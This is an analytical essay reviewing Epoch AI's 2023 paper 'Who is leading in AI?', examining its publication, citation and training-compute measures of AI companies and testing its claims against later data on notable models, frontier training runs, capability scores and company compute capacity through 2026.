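# Epoch AI's 2023 paper "Who is leading in AI?" and how its findings compare with later trends

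## What the 2023 paper measured and what it claimed

Private companies build most of the best-known AI systems, but there is no agreed way to tell which company is ahead. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compares companies on several measures: how much AI research each had published, how often other researchers cited that research, how large a model the company had trained, and how many of the techniques inside large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) came from its staff. The paper appeared online on 24 November 2023, but its data end on 1 June 2023, a few months after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its model GPT-4.

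Ben Cottier, Tamay Besiroglu and David Owen worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI and publishes analyses of it. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, it began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered information on hundreds of machine learning models. It became an organisation in 2022, after a paper on the growth of computing power in AI drew attention. Besiroglu also had a post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Owen had only joined Epoch that year. Cottier now runs its research on data centres.

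### Terms

Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it, its parameters, until its outputs improve. Training compute is all the arithmetic this takes. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Developers often keep the total to themselves, so outsiders estimate it, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* sets out two ways of doing so. If the design of the model and the amount of data are public, the estimator can count operations:

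training compute ≈ 2 × 3 × connections × training examples × passes through the data

The 2 is there because each connection needs one multiplication and one addition, and the 3 because correcting the model after an example takes about twice as much computation as running the example through it. Training a model with 100 billion connections once on a trillion examples therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The other method multiplies training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. Either method can be very inaccurate. Epoch AI now rates its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30 in either direction, depending on how much the developer has disclosed.

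The frontier usually means the most capable models at a given date. In discussions of compute, it means the largest training runs, and Epoch's database counts a model as a frontier model if it was in the top ten by training compute when it came out. The two definitions can pick out different models, since a company may get better results with less compute.

Around the time of the paper, Epoch AI's curators classed a model as notable if it improved on the best result in a recognised test, had more than 1,000 citations, mattered historically or had many users. Epoch AI has since raised the citation threshold to 5,000 and added a criterion for expensive training runs, so counts of notable models made in 2023 and 2026 are not quite comparable.

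An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, with or without limits on use. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a current example. GPT-4 is not open-weight, because users can access it only through services that run it for them.

The last term, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), was introduced after the 2023 paper. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number for general ability. The statistical method estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on several benchmarks, and a model scores higher for doing well on the harder ones. Epoch AI chose an arbitrary scale on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch also warns that developers of open-weight models may tune them to the benchmarks more aggressively, in which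 case the index would understate their gap to closed models. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the paper behind the index, though Epoch owns the index.

### The question and the data

Cottier and colleagues asked which companies lead AI research, and they drew on three sources.

*Who is leading in AI?* takes its publication data from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work. OpenAlex launched in January 2022 to replace a Microsoft database that was about to close (Priem, Piwowar and Orr, 2022, *OpenAlex*). Software reads the affiliation each author lists and matches it to a register of institutions. The comparison of companies depends on this step, because a company gets no credit for a paper if the software misses its name.

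OpenAlex's data on institutions is incomplete and sometimes wrong. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, cite one study in which more than 60% of records lacked some or all of their institutional information, and another in which 24% of the documents listed under a French engineering school belonged to other institutions. The missing affiliations are mostly in older work and in the social sciences and humanities, so AI papers are probably less affected. But Cottier and colleagues found that OpenAlex had filed the work of SenseTime, a large Chinese AI company, under "Group Sense", and they had to rename it. When they checked affiliation texts against company names, an average of 9% did not match. They regard that as a loose upper limit on the error, since the text field was empty in most of those cases. They ended up with 66,175 publications from January 2010 to June 2023.

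The training compute figures came from Epoch's own database, which began with 123 milestone systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) and held 818 by late 2023. For the third source, which was new, Epoch listed techniques that large language models rely on, traced each to the company that first published it, and recorded which of the ten largest documented models used it.

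The paper does not measure industry against academia, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. Its introduction says that industry has come to play a major role and carries out nearly all of the largest training runs, but it relies on earlier studies for this, including one by Sevilla and colleagues. The paper's own data could not settle how the two compare, because every publication in the dataset has at least one author at a selected company. The results also exclude techniques with purely academic origins, such as Adam, a very widely used method for adjusting parameters during training. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) does compare company papers with academic ones.

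### How a company got onto the list

Thousands of companies have published something about AI, so the authors first had to cut the field down. They took two counts for each company. One was its citations among the 100,000 most cited works in AI and machine learning. The other was its number of notable models in Epoch's database. Citations run to the thousands and notable models to the dozens at most, so they converted each count to a standard score, which says how far a company lies above or below the average:

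standard score = (company's count − average count) ÷ standard deviation

"Who is leading in AI?" then added the two scores and kept the top 25 companies. It dropped two that had made the list only because of a single outlier, leaving 23.

It made sense to combine the counts, because OpenAI would have missed the cut on citations alone and SenseTime would have missed it on notable models alone. OpenAI was small and published little, while SenseTime did not publicise many of its systems. "Who is leading in AI?" acknowledges that 25 was a somewhat arbitrary number. This probably did little harm at the top of the table, since the scores fall steeply after the first five companies.

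The rule puts young companies at a large disadvantage because both counts are running totals, which grow with age. Suppose, for illustration, that the average company has 2,000 citations, with a standard deviation of 5,000, and two notable models, with a standard deviation of four. A company that gains 2,000 citations and builds one notable model every year will score 3.6 + 2.0 = 5.6 after ten years. An equally productive company that is only two years old will score 0.4 + 0 = 0.4.

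"Who is leading in AI?" discusses Anthropic, which started in 2021 and makes the Claude models, only in terms of compute, because the company had emerged too recently for the paper's publication measures. The paper's findings about very new companies therefore rest on one of its several measures. Publication measures are also a poor guide to companies of any age that build strong models but publish few papers.

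Unlike the 2023 paper, Epoch AI's later database of AI companies had no formal criteria for inclusion. Epoch gave priority to developers whose models were near the frontier in ability or who mattered most commercially. It classed Microsoft as a cloud computing company and put off adding it, although Microsoft was one of the top two companies by publication count in the 2023 paper. The answer to "who is leading" therefore depends a good deal on which companies are included.

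### What the authors found

Google, OpenAI and Meta came out ahead overall. Google and Microsoft had the most publications and citations, but OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind earned more citations per paper. "Who is leading in AI?" counted DeepMind separately from Google because it had long operated independently, although both had the same parent company. DeepMind merged with Google's other main AI lab in 2023. OpenAI had the largest known training run, GPT-4, and Google had contributed the most widely used techniques. Chinese companies such as Tencent and Baidu did worse on many of the measures, though SenseTime was a clear exception in citations per author.

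### Five claims to test

Nearly all of this describes the past. The paper says only that its results "suggest how this may continue into the future", and it gives no dates or probabilities for any prediction. Later data can still test five of its claims, as long as those claims are kept separate from what a reader might extrapolate from them.

1. Google, OpenAI and Meta lead on all measures. The authors called the three "especially prolific across all the metrics", which is weaker than saying that each came first, or even near first, on everything. Their own results would not support the stronger reading. Microsoft had more citations in total than OpenAI or Meta, and Meta's training runs had always been smaller than the largest of the day. That these three would still be in front in 2026 is an extrapolation. Any later check also has to treat Google and DeepMind as one company.

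2. Newcomers can match incumbents in compute. What the authors observed is that OpenAI and Anthropic had matched or overtaken older companies such as Google. To conclude that new companies in general can do this is to generalise from two cases, and neither started from nothing. OpenAI had a partnership with Microsoft from 2019, and Anthropic began with a large number of former OpenAI employees.

3. Chinese companies trail in research impact, perhaps because of a talent gap. The first half is a finding about papers and citations. The second half is a guess, and the authors worded it as one ("a potential talent gap"). They added that much Chinese AI research never appears in the venues OpenAlex covers, and that Tencent had received more patents since 2010 than Microsoft or Google. Epoch was less careful when it summarised the work. The abstract of *Who is leading in AI?* has Chinese companies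 behind on "many of these metrics", while in Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* this became "all of these metrics". Neither text predicts that Chinese models would stay behind in ability, though a reader could easily come away thinking so.

4. Chinese industry could quickly scale up its compute, with uncertain benefit. This is the closest the authors came to a forecast, and it is a hard one to get wrong. If Chinese companies scaled up fast, the claim holds; if they did not, they still "could" have. The support for it is thin too. The authors refer back to their results on compute, which mostly concern the rapid growth of American companies and mention Baidu only as one of several firms within a factor of 100 of GPT-4. The more useful part is the doubt they expressed about whether more compute would make up for other weaknesses, such as talent. That doubt can be tested, by looking at how good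 Chinese models became and how much compute went into them.

5. Gaps in the public record of compute are minor. The authors expected any missing or inaccurate entries to be "relatively minor and unlikely to affect the overall leadership trends", and then conceded that undisclosed training runs left some uncertainty. They meant the record as it stood in 2023. Even then they had to leave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 out of their count of techniques, because the developers had not said enough about how they built them. Disclosure has become worse since. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of the university's yearly report on AI, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that no longer reveal parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Those are the very figures that go into an estimate of training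 compute.

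## Publications, citations and industry's lead over academia

The claim that Chinese companies trail in research impact rests almost entirely on citation counts, as does part of the claim that Google, OpenAI and Meta lead. These counts are less precise than they look because they depend on a series of choices about what to count and on a database with many gaps.

### How the authors counted

The 66,175 publications in *Who is leading in AI?* are works that OpenAlex had tagged as AI or machine learning. About 14% of the entries in the first list were duplicates, such as the same paper on two websites, and Cottier and colleagues kept the copy with more citations.

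Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so "Who is leading in AI?" counts only the citations a paper received in its year of publication and the three years after. For a 2015 paper, that means citations through the end of 2018. If a paper had authors at two of the companies, each company got full credit. This mattered little, since only 3.6% of the papers had authors at more than one of them.

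Totals favour large companies, so the authors also worked out a figure per person. For each year they divided the company's citations by the number of different people who had published from it, and then they averaged over the years:

citations per author = average over all years of (citations to that year's papers ÷ that year's unique authors)

"Who is leading in AI?" averages each company's yearly citations per author, which strongly favors a lab that was tiny in the year of its biggest success. Suppose a company has ten authors and 2,000 citations in one year, and 100 other authors and 2,000 citations in the next. Its yearly figures are 200 and 20, so it scores 110. Dividing all 4,000 citations by all 110 authors would give about 36.

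### The results

Google and Microsoft had the most total citations. Microsoft ranked that high because it published so many papers, 14,550 with an average of 23 citations each, while Google's 10,094 papers averaged 43. The order is different for citations per author. OpenAI had 96, DeepMind 47, SenseTime 37 and Microsoft 26, while most of the Chinese companies had far fewer.

Part of that Chinese shortfall may come from how the measure works. Baidu's papers averaged 19 citations each, not far below Microsoft's 23, so much of Baidu's gap per author must come from something other than citations per paper, such as longer author lists or the averaging over years. This is a caveat to the talent gap that "Who is leading in AI?" goes on to suggest.

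Chinese companies trailed over 2010–2023 as a whole, but Tencent no longer did in the second half of the period. "Who is leading in AI?" also reports the two halves separately, and Tencent rose from fewer than 10 citations per author in 2010–2016 to more than 30 in 2017–2023, about level with Microsoft. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei stayed behind.

### How easily the numbers move

OpenAlex had linked only 81 works to OpenAI, although a search for the company's name in the affiliation texts turned up 236. *Who is leading in AI?* collected titles from OpenAI's research page, matched them to OpenAlex records and found 82 papers missing from the study's dataset. Adding them doubled OpenAI's paper count to 163 and raised its citations from about 13,000 to 20,000. But its yearly citations per author fell from 163 to 96, because its average number of authors per year rose from 16 to 31.

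The new totals explain only about half of that fall. Citations rose by roughly 54% and authors by 94%, which would have cut the ratio by a fifth, but it fell by two fifths. The rest presumably comes from the averaging. In some years, the earlier data had shown only a few people at OpenAI and a famous paper, and the added records showed a larger staff.

OpenAI still came first after the correction, but no other company's data was corrected. DeepMind's probably needed it too, since OpenAlex had linked 801 works to DeepMind while a name search found 1,182. The scores of 96 and 47 therefore come from data of different quality, and it is hard to say whether a proper correction would raise or lower DeepMind's score.

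A single mislabelled paper could have caused a larger error. The original paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, had no authors at companies. A journal reprinted it in 2017, when one of its authors, Ilya Sutskever, was at OpenAI, and OpenAlex credited the reprint to OpenAI. OpenAlex also mixed up the authors' affiliations, placing Sutskever at Google and his co-author Geoffrey Hinton at OpenAI. The reprint had 18,199 citations, almost as many as OpenAI's whole corrected total, though some would have fallen outside the counting window. Epoch AI removed the reprint by hand.

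The dataset also has too few papers from 2022 and, to a lesser extent, 2021, because Microsoft Academic Graph, one of OpenAlex's main sources, stopped adding new records in May 2021. The authors kept those years in and argue that their main conclusions also hold for earlier periods. This is only partly reassuring, because their later period, 2017–2023, includes the years with too few papers, and their earlier one, 2010–2016, covers little more than OpenAI's first year. Papers from 2020 onwards also had less than the full window to collect citations, so both problems affect the years in which large language models took off.

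Finally, OpenAlex's citation counts differ from those of Semantic Scholar, another citation database. For the 42,255 papers that the authors could match, Semantic Scholar had on average 1.9 times as many citations, and they could not tell which database was right. The gap varied by company, so it could affect the ranking. Semantic Scholar's counts were 4.2 times as high for OpenAI, 3.6 times as high for DeepMind, and about twice as high for Google, Microsoft, Meta and the large Chinese companies. The authors argue that using the higher counts would put OpenAI and DeepMind even further ahead and leave the Chinese companies about where they were relative to Google, Microsoft and Meta. Correcting the errors they found would therefore mostly strengthen their conclusions.

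The order seems right to me, and changing the citation window had little effect on it. With a one-year window, the top five companies by total citations stayed the same. With no limit, the top six did, although Google's lead over Microsoft was no longer significant. The sizes of the gaps are less reliable. The figures of 47 for DeepMind and 26 for Microsoft don't show that a DeepMind researcher had 1.8 times the impact of one at Microsoft.

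### Does industry lead academia?

Epoch AI's paper takes industry's lead over academia as given. The best-known evidence for that lead comes from a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who found that industry's share of the ten largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They measured size by number of parameters, according to Eastwood's *Study*, an account of their work for MIT's business school. About 70% of people with a PhD in AI were going into industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. In 2021, US government agencies outside the Defense Department put $1.5 billion into academic AI research, the same amount Google had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

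A list of the ten largest models is bound to favour whoever has the most money, so it is a poor guide to the rest of the field. But the gap in resources has kept growing. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in AI supercomputers in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The true shift may be larger, because companies disclose less about their machines. However, academics can rent time on some of the companies' machines.

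Industry also leads in a broader count of models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses Epoch AI's list of notable models, attributes 87 of the 95 models from 2025 to industry and one to academia. Five were collaborations between the two.

Academia publishes far more AI papers than industry, though. In 2024 it wrote 68.1% of them, and industry wrote 11.5%. Even for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies are best equipped to build, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counts 4,851 papers from academic institutions and 1,425 from companies. Google and Microsoft were the two most prolific single institutions, but academia's total was higher because 611 universities contributed, compared with 163 companies.

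Industry's share of the most cited papers has also fallen. Industry had 17 of the top 100 from 2021 and 19 from 2022, but only six from 2024. These figures exaggerate the decline because they leave out papers that companies wrote with universities. Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 from 2024, more than the six credited to industry as a whole. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) also counts the joint papers, but only up to 2023. With those included, companies had at least 48 of the top 100 in 2021, 54 in 2022 and 32 in 2023, which is still a large drop.

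### Why companies can lead in models and not in papers

The simplest explanation is that companies now publish less of their work. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined notably, though it was still higher in 2024 than in 2014. They suggest that companies may have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products. But the conferences grew tenfold over the decade, so a company's share could fall even if it presented as many papers as before.

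Companies have published less without becoming less influential among researchers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) finds that the share of industry-funded papers has fallen by 14% since 2020, while the AI community has engaged more with them. It also finds that top conferences have become less important for getting these papers cited.

The Chinese news report *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a study by John Ioannidis of Stanford and his team that gives more direct evidence about the newer companies. They searched for papers from all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, that had existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted a paper only if someone at the company was its first or corresponding author. More than half of the companies had no such papers, and together the unicorns accounted for 0.1% of the AI papers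 published in 2025. OpenAI received nearly 40% of the group's citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more such papers.

Ioannidis's study understates what AI companies make public because it did not track blog posts and technical reports, where many of them now announce their results. It also does not cover companies listed on the stock market, such as Google's parent. Ahmed, whom 许 quotes, thinks that AI companies gain little from disclosure, whereas drug companies can publish their findings under the protection of patents. The usual example is Google, which published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Its competitors then built on it without paying. In June 2026, Bratton (2026), in *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers*, reported that the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski was urging academics to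 publish more openly in response to the retreat from publishing.

So the 2023 paper's publication measures, already a poor guide to companies that publish little, have become less useful still.

A second explanation is that citations accumulate slowly, which affects both sides of the comparison. The list of top papers from 2024 will change as citations come in. A model can also become notable through citations, and Stanford HAI warns in the 2025 edition of its report that academic work may take years to gain that recognition. The count of one academic model for 2025 is therefore likely to rise.

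Lastly, two of Epoch AI's criteria for notable models, heavy use and expensive training, favour companies. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* gives the thresholds as a million monthly users and $1 million, and few university projects reach either. A model also counts as a collaboration only if companies and universities each supply at least 30% of the authors, so some "industry" models may have academics among their authors. The 87-to-one ratio therefore partly reflects Epoch's criteria, though different criteria could not have put academia ahead.

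Shares for particular years are even less certain. In its 2025 edition, Stanford HAI reported that industry produced 60% of notable models in 2023 and about 90% in 2024. Industry clearly leads, but the size of that one-year jump is uncertain because the database has grown since then. It held 105 models from 2023 and 61 from 2024 at the time, and 119 and 98 a year later. If Epoch only added models and did not reclassify any, industry's share for 2023 could now be anywhere from about 53% to 65%, and the range for 2024 is wider.

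### Which companies and countries are ahead now

The same list gives a first check on the 2023 ranking. The counts below come from Stanford HAI, which includes DeepMind under Google.

| Company | Notable models, 2014–2025 | Of these, in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 191 | 12 |
| Meta | 86 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 59 | 19 |
| Alibaba | 25 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 13 | 7 |
| Baidu | 13 | 1 |

OpenAI and Google still lead in notable models, but in 2025 Meta was behind them and also behind xAI, which had five, and DeepSeek, which had four. Alibaba, one of the companies with low citations per author in 2023, produced nearly as many notable models as Google. Baidu, which the 2023 paper treated as a leading Chinese company, had one. Companies that release many versions rank higher in a count like this, and a minor model counts as much as a major one, so the count is weak evidence about quality. But it does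 show that a company's citation record up to 2023 was a poor guide to how many notable models it would release in 2025.

China had 33 of the 100 most cited papers from 2021 and 41 of those from 2024, while the United States fell from 64 to 46. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both. Almost all of China's gain came in 2024, the year whose list is most likely to change. These papers come from universities more often than from companies, so they are better evidence about Chinese research in general than about Tencent or Baidu.

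## The largest training runs by company

*Who is leading in AI?* also compares companies by the largest training run each had made public, because a company can rank high on citations for a paper its staff wrote years ago. Training compute goes into actual models, so it should better reflect what people mean when they ask who is ahead.

### How the authors compared companies

"Who is leading in AI?" tracks each company's largest publicly known training run up to each date, and plots the ten companies with the largest runs as of 1 June 2023. The comparison leaves out any run that a company never announced, or had finished but not yet released.

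When a developer discloses neither the model's size nor its data, only the hardware method of estimating compute is left. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer trains a model for 100 days on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the chips reach 40% of that speed:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the run took 60 days at 30% of peak speed, the estimate falls to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Outsiders may have a fair idea of how many chips a company owns, but they often have to guess how long a run took and how close to peak speed the chips ran.

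"Who is leading in AI?" ranks OpenAI's GPT-4 first, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ahead of Google's PaLM 2 at 7 × 10²⁴ and Anthropic's Claude 2 at 4 × 10²⁴. (Claude 2 came out in July 2023, after the cut-off for the rest of the data.) Google had led for much of the 2010s. OpenAI, founded in 2015, first caught up with DeepMind's AlphaGo systems, which played the board game Go, and then overtook every other company. Meta came closest to the frontier in May 2022, when it was still behind by a factor of six.

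The claim that newcomers had caught up with Google is fair for OpenAI. Anthropic's largest run used a little over half as much compute as Google's PaLM 2, but both figures are outside estimates, so either run could have been the larger one.

### Growth rates, and a test of them

*Who is leading in AI?* gives growth as totals over periods of different lengths. A yearly rate makes them comparable:

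yearly rate = (total growth)^(1 ÷ number of years)

The compute used in Google's largest training run grew about 10 million-fold in 11 years, or 4.3x a year. OpenAI's and Meta's grew about a million-fold in six years, or 10x a year. The average for notable models grew about 4,000-fold in six years, or 4x a year.

These rates can be tested against later models, though the paper did not present them as a forecast. The comparison here runs from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released about 2.3 years later, in July 2025. Epoch AI now estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶.

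| Yearly rate | Where the rate comes from | Largest run in July 2025 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | Average notable model | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 4.3x | Google's largest run | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 10x | OpenAI's and Meta's largest runs | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 3.9x | What happened, GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Projecting forward at Google's growth rate gives a result close to the actual figure, while the 10x rate gives one about nine times too high. This is expected because OpenAI and Meta started from small runs and were catching up. Once a company reaches the frontier, it can increase its training compute only as fast as it can buy chips.

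The good fit is less reliable than it seems, because Epoch labels the Grok 4 compute figure "speculative", its lowest confidence grade, which allows for an error of up to a factor of 30 in either direction. Taken literally, that range runs from below GPT-4's compute to 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which includes even the 10x projection. The real error is probably much smaller, because a lot is known about xAI's data centres.

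The choice of end date matters more. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the record had kept growing 4.3x a year, it would have reached about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, seven times Grok 4's compute. Measured from GPT-4 to that month, the record grew only about 2.5x a year. Either the largest runs grew much more slowly after mid-2025, or companies kept scaling them up without disclosing it.

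Epoch's headline trend does not settle this question because it describes the years before the question arose. It shows compute for frontier language models growing about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there is little data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

### Who has held the record since 2023

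On 6 December 2023, twelve days after the paper went online, Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-4, the largest known run until then. A run of that size takes months, so Google had probably already finished the world's largest run when the paper came out.

Meta then came closer to the lead than it ever had in the paper's data. Its Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra took about 1.3 times as much.

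xAI, which the paper does not mention, set the next record in February 2025 with Grok 3. Musk had announced the company in July 2023, six weeks after the paper's data ended. Grok 3's training used an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, seven times as much as Gemini 1.0 Ultra's. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), it was the first model in Epoch's data above 10²⁶ FLOP. Five months later, xAI released Grok 4, which used even more compute.

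xAI is good evidence for the claim in "Who is leading in AI?" that newcomers can match incumbents in compute. The paper gave two examples, and xAI was faster than either, setting the world record for training compute 19 months after the company was announced. But xAI was backed by one of the world's richest people, so its success is weak evidence about the prospects of an ordinary start-up.

Meta fell behind again. Llama 3.1 used about 9 times less training compute than Grok 3 and 13 times less than Grok 4, a wider gap than Meta's narrowest in 2022. Meta may have trained a larger model since then, but its total stock of chips is now a better guide to its position than any single training run.

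No training run larger than Grok 4's had become public by autumn 2026. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), guesses that a run Anthropic has postponed until January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times as much as Grok 4's.

### Does the largest run still mark the leader?

In March 2023, GPT-4 was the best model and had the largest known training run. Since 2025, the largest known run has not produced the best model. The table lists Epoch AI's compute estimates alongside scores on its capabilities index, the ECI.

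| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 130.0 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 141.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |

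GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored higher, apparently with an eighth of the compute. The difference in score is probably real, because the upper end of Grok 4's uncertainty range is 149.4. The difference in compute is less certain, because both estimates are speculative and a factor of eight is well within the error that Epoch allows for.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 are a better pair to compare, because Epoch has more confidence in both compute figures and the models came out a week apart. Claude scored three points higher with about a tenth of the compute, though the ranges overlap. Compute explains improvement within a company no better. Grok 4 scored almost nine points higher than Grok 3 with 1.4 times the compute, whereas Grok 3 scored 13 points higher than GPT-4 with 17 times the compute.

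Anthropic confirmed part of this picture in December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP and that public estimates had typically been too high. Some of the models below that threshold advanced the frontier. Kaplan wrote that "in many cases they used considerably less", as quoted by backslashN.

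In the same thread, Nesov replied that his outside estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models had been 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but that he now thinks several Opus models stayed below 10²⁶. He had based the estimate partly on the economics of running the models, since a company's profit margin on a model depends on its size. He also points out that "most" allows for exceptions, and he suspects that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, are among them. His working figure for Fable 5 is 3 × 10²⁶, which would still be less training compute than Grok 4 used.

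Kaplan's data on pretraining loss help explain how a smaller run can produce a better model. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, a model trained to reason at length, but scored 137 to o3's 149.

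These comparisons are rough, because the two companies measure loss on different text and the index scores come from different test settings. They also do not show that compute is unimportant, since a company could have pretrained a modest model and then used a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. That explanation does not fit Anthropic's 2026 models, because the company clarified that its figures include reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement must have come from better methods, which is also Anthropic's explanation.

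Compute thresholds in law have the same problem. Anthropic supported a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point when it backed a California law on frontier AI, but that threshold would not cover most of its own 2026 models. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), which reports remarks by co-founder Sam McCandlish. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

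### The case that compute still matters

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and the companies' behaviour supports this. But a single training run is a poor measure of how much compute a company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total capacity that five American developers had at the end of 2025. It bases these estimates on the companies' disclosures of electrical power where these exist, and otherwise on financial filings, analysts' estimates and studies of data centres. It measures capacity in multiples of the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

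| Developer | Capacity, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The company with the largest known training run ranks last by total capacity. The top three, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are also the three with the leading models in late 2026. On this evidence, total capacity is a much better indicator of which companies lead than the size of their largest training run.

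OpenAI's capacity would have allowed a far larger run than any it has announced. If an H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1.7 million of them running for 100 days at 40% of that speed would perform about 6 × 10²⁷ operations, twelve times the total for Grok 4's training. But about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served its users, and in 2024 most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than the final training of models. A company that uses its chips this way may learn how to train better models while its largest run stays modest, and a record run may show only that a company put an unusually large share of its chips into one model.

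OpenAI's computing capacity also rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, or roughly 4x a year, close to the long-run growth rate of Google's largest training runs. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

Anthropic has grown faster from a lower base. In 2024 and 2025 its cloud computing bill was reportedly a little over 40% of OpenAI's. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. At that pace it would spend close to $40 billion a year, not far from OpenAI's budget.

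Some of this money goes to xAI, which had overtaken every other company on the paper's measure of compute but had weaker models than Anthropic. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of the two Memphis data centres that provide most of xAI's computing power, and part of the other, for up to $15 billion a year.

Meta has the money to catch up and is trying to. In late 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers very large pay packages. Meta as a whole owned more computing power than OpenAI rented, but used much of it to run the recommendation systems behind its advertising and feeds. The wide interval in the table mostly reflects uncertainty about how many of its chips Meta uses for these systems.

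This is decent evidence that compute helps companies build leading models, but the causation may also run the other way. Companies with good models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more chips, many of which are used only to serve those customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it made its big compute deals during and after that growth. Its capacity at the end of 2026 will therefore partly result from the strength of its earlier models.

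### Were the gaps in the record minor?

"Who is leading in AI?" predicted that gaps in the public record would be minor, which was roughly right for 2023. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 has barely changed since. Because of Google's unreleased Gemini run, the paper was probably wrong about which company had the largest training run when it was published, but it already listed Google among its three leaders. Kaplan's remark about high estimates might also apply to Claude 2. If so, Anthropic was further behind Google than the paper suggests, which weakens one of the paper's two examples of a newcomer catching up.

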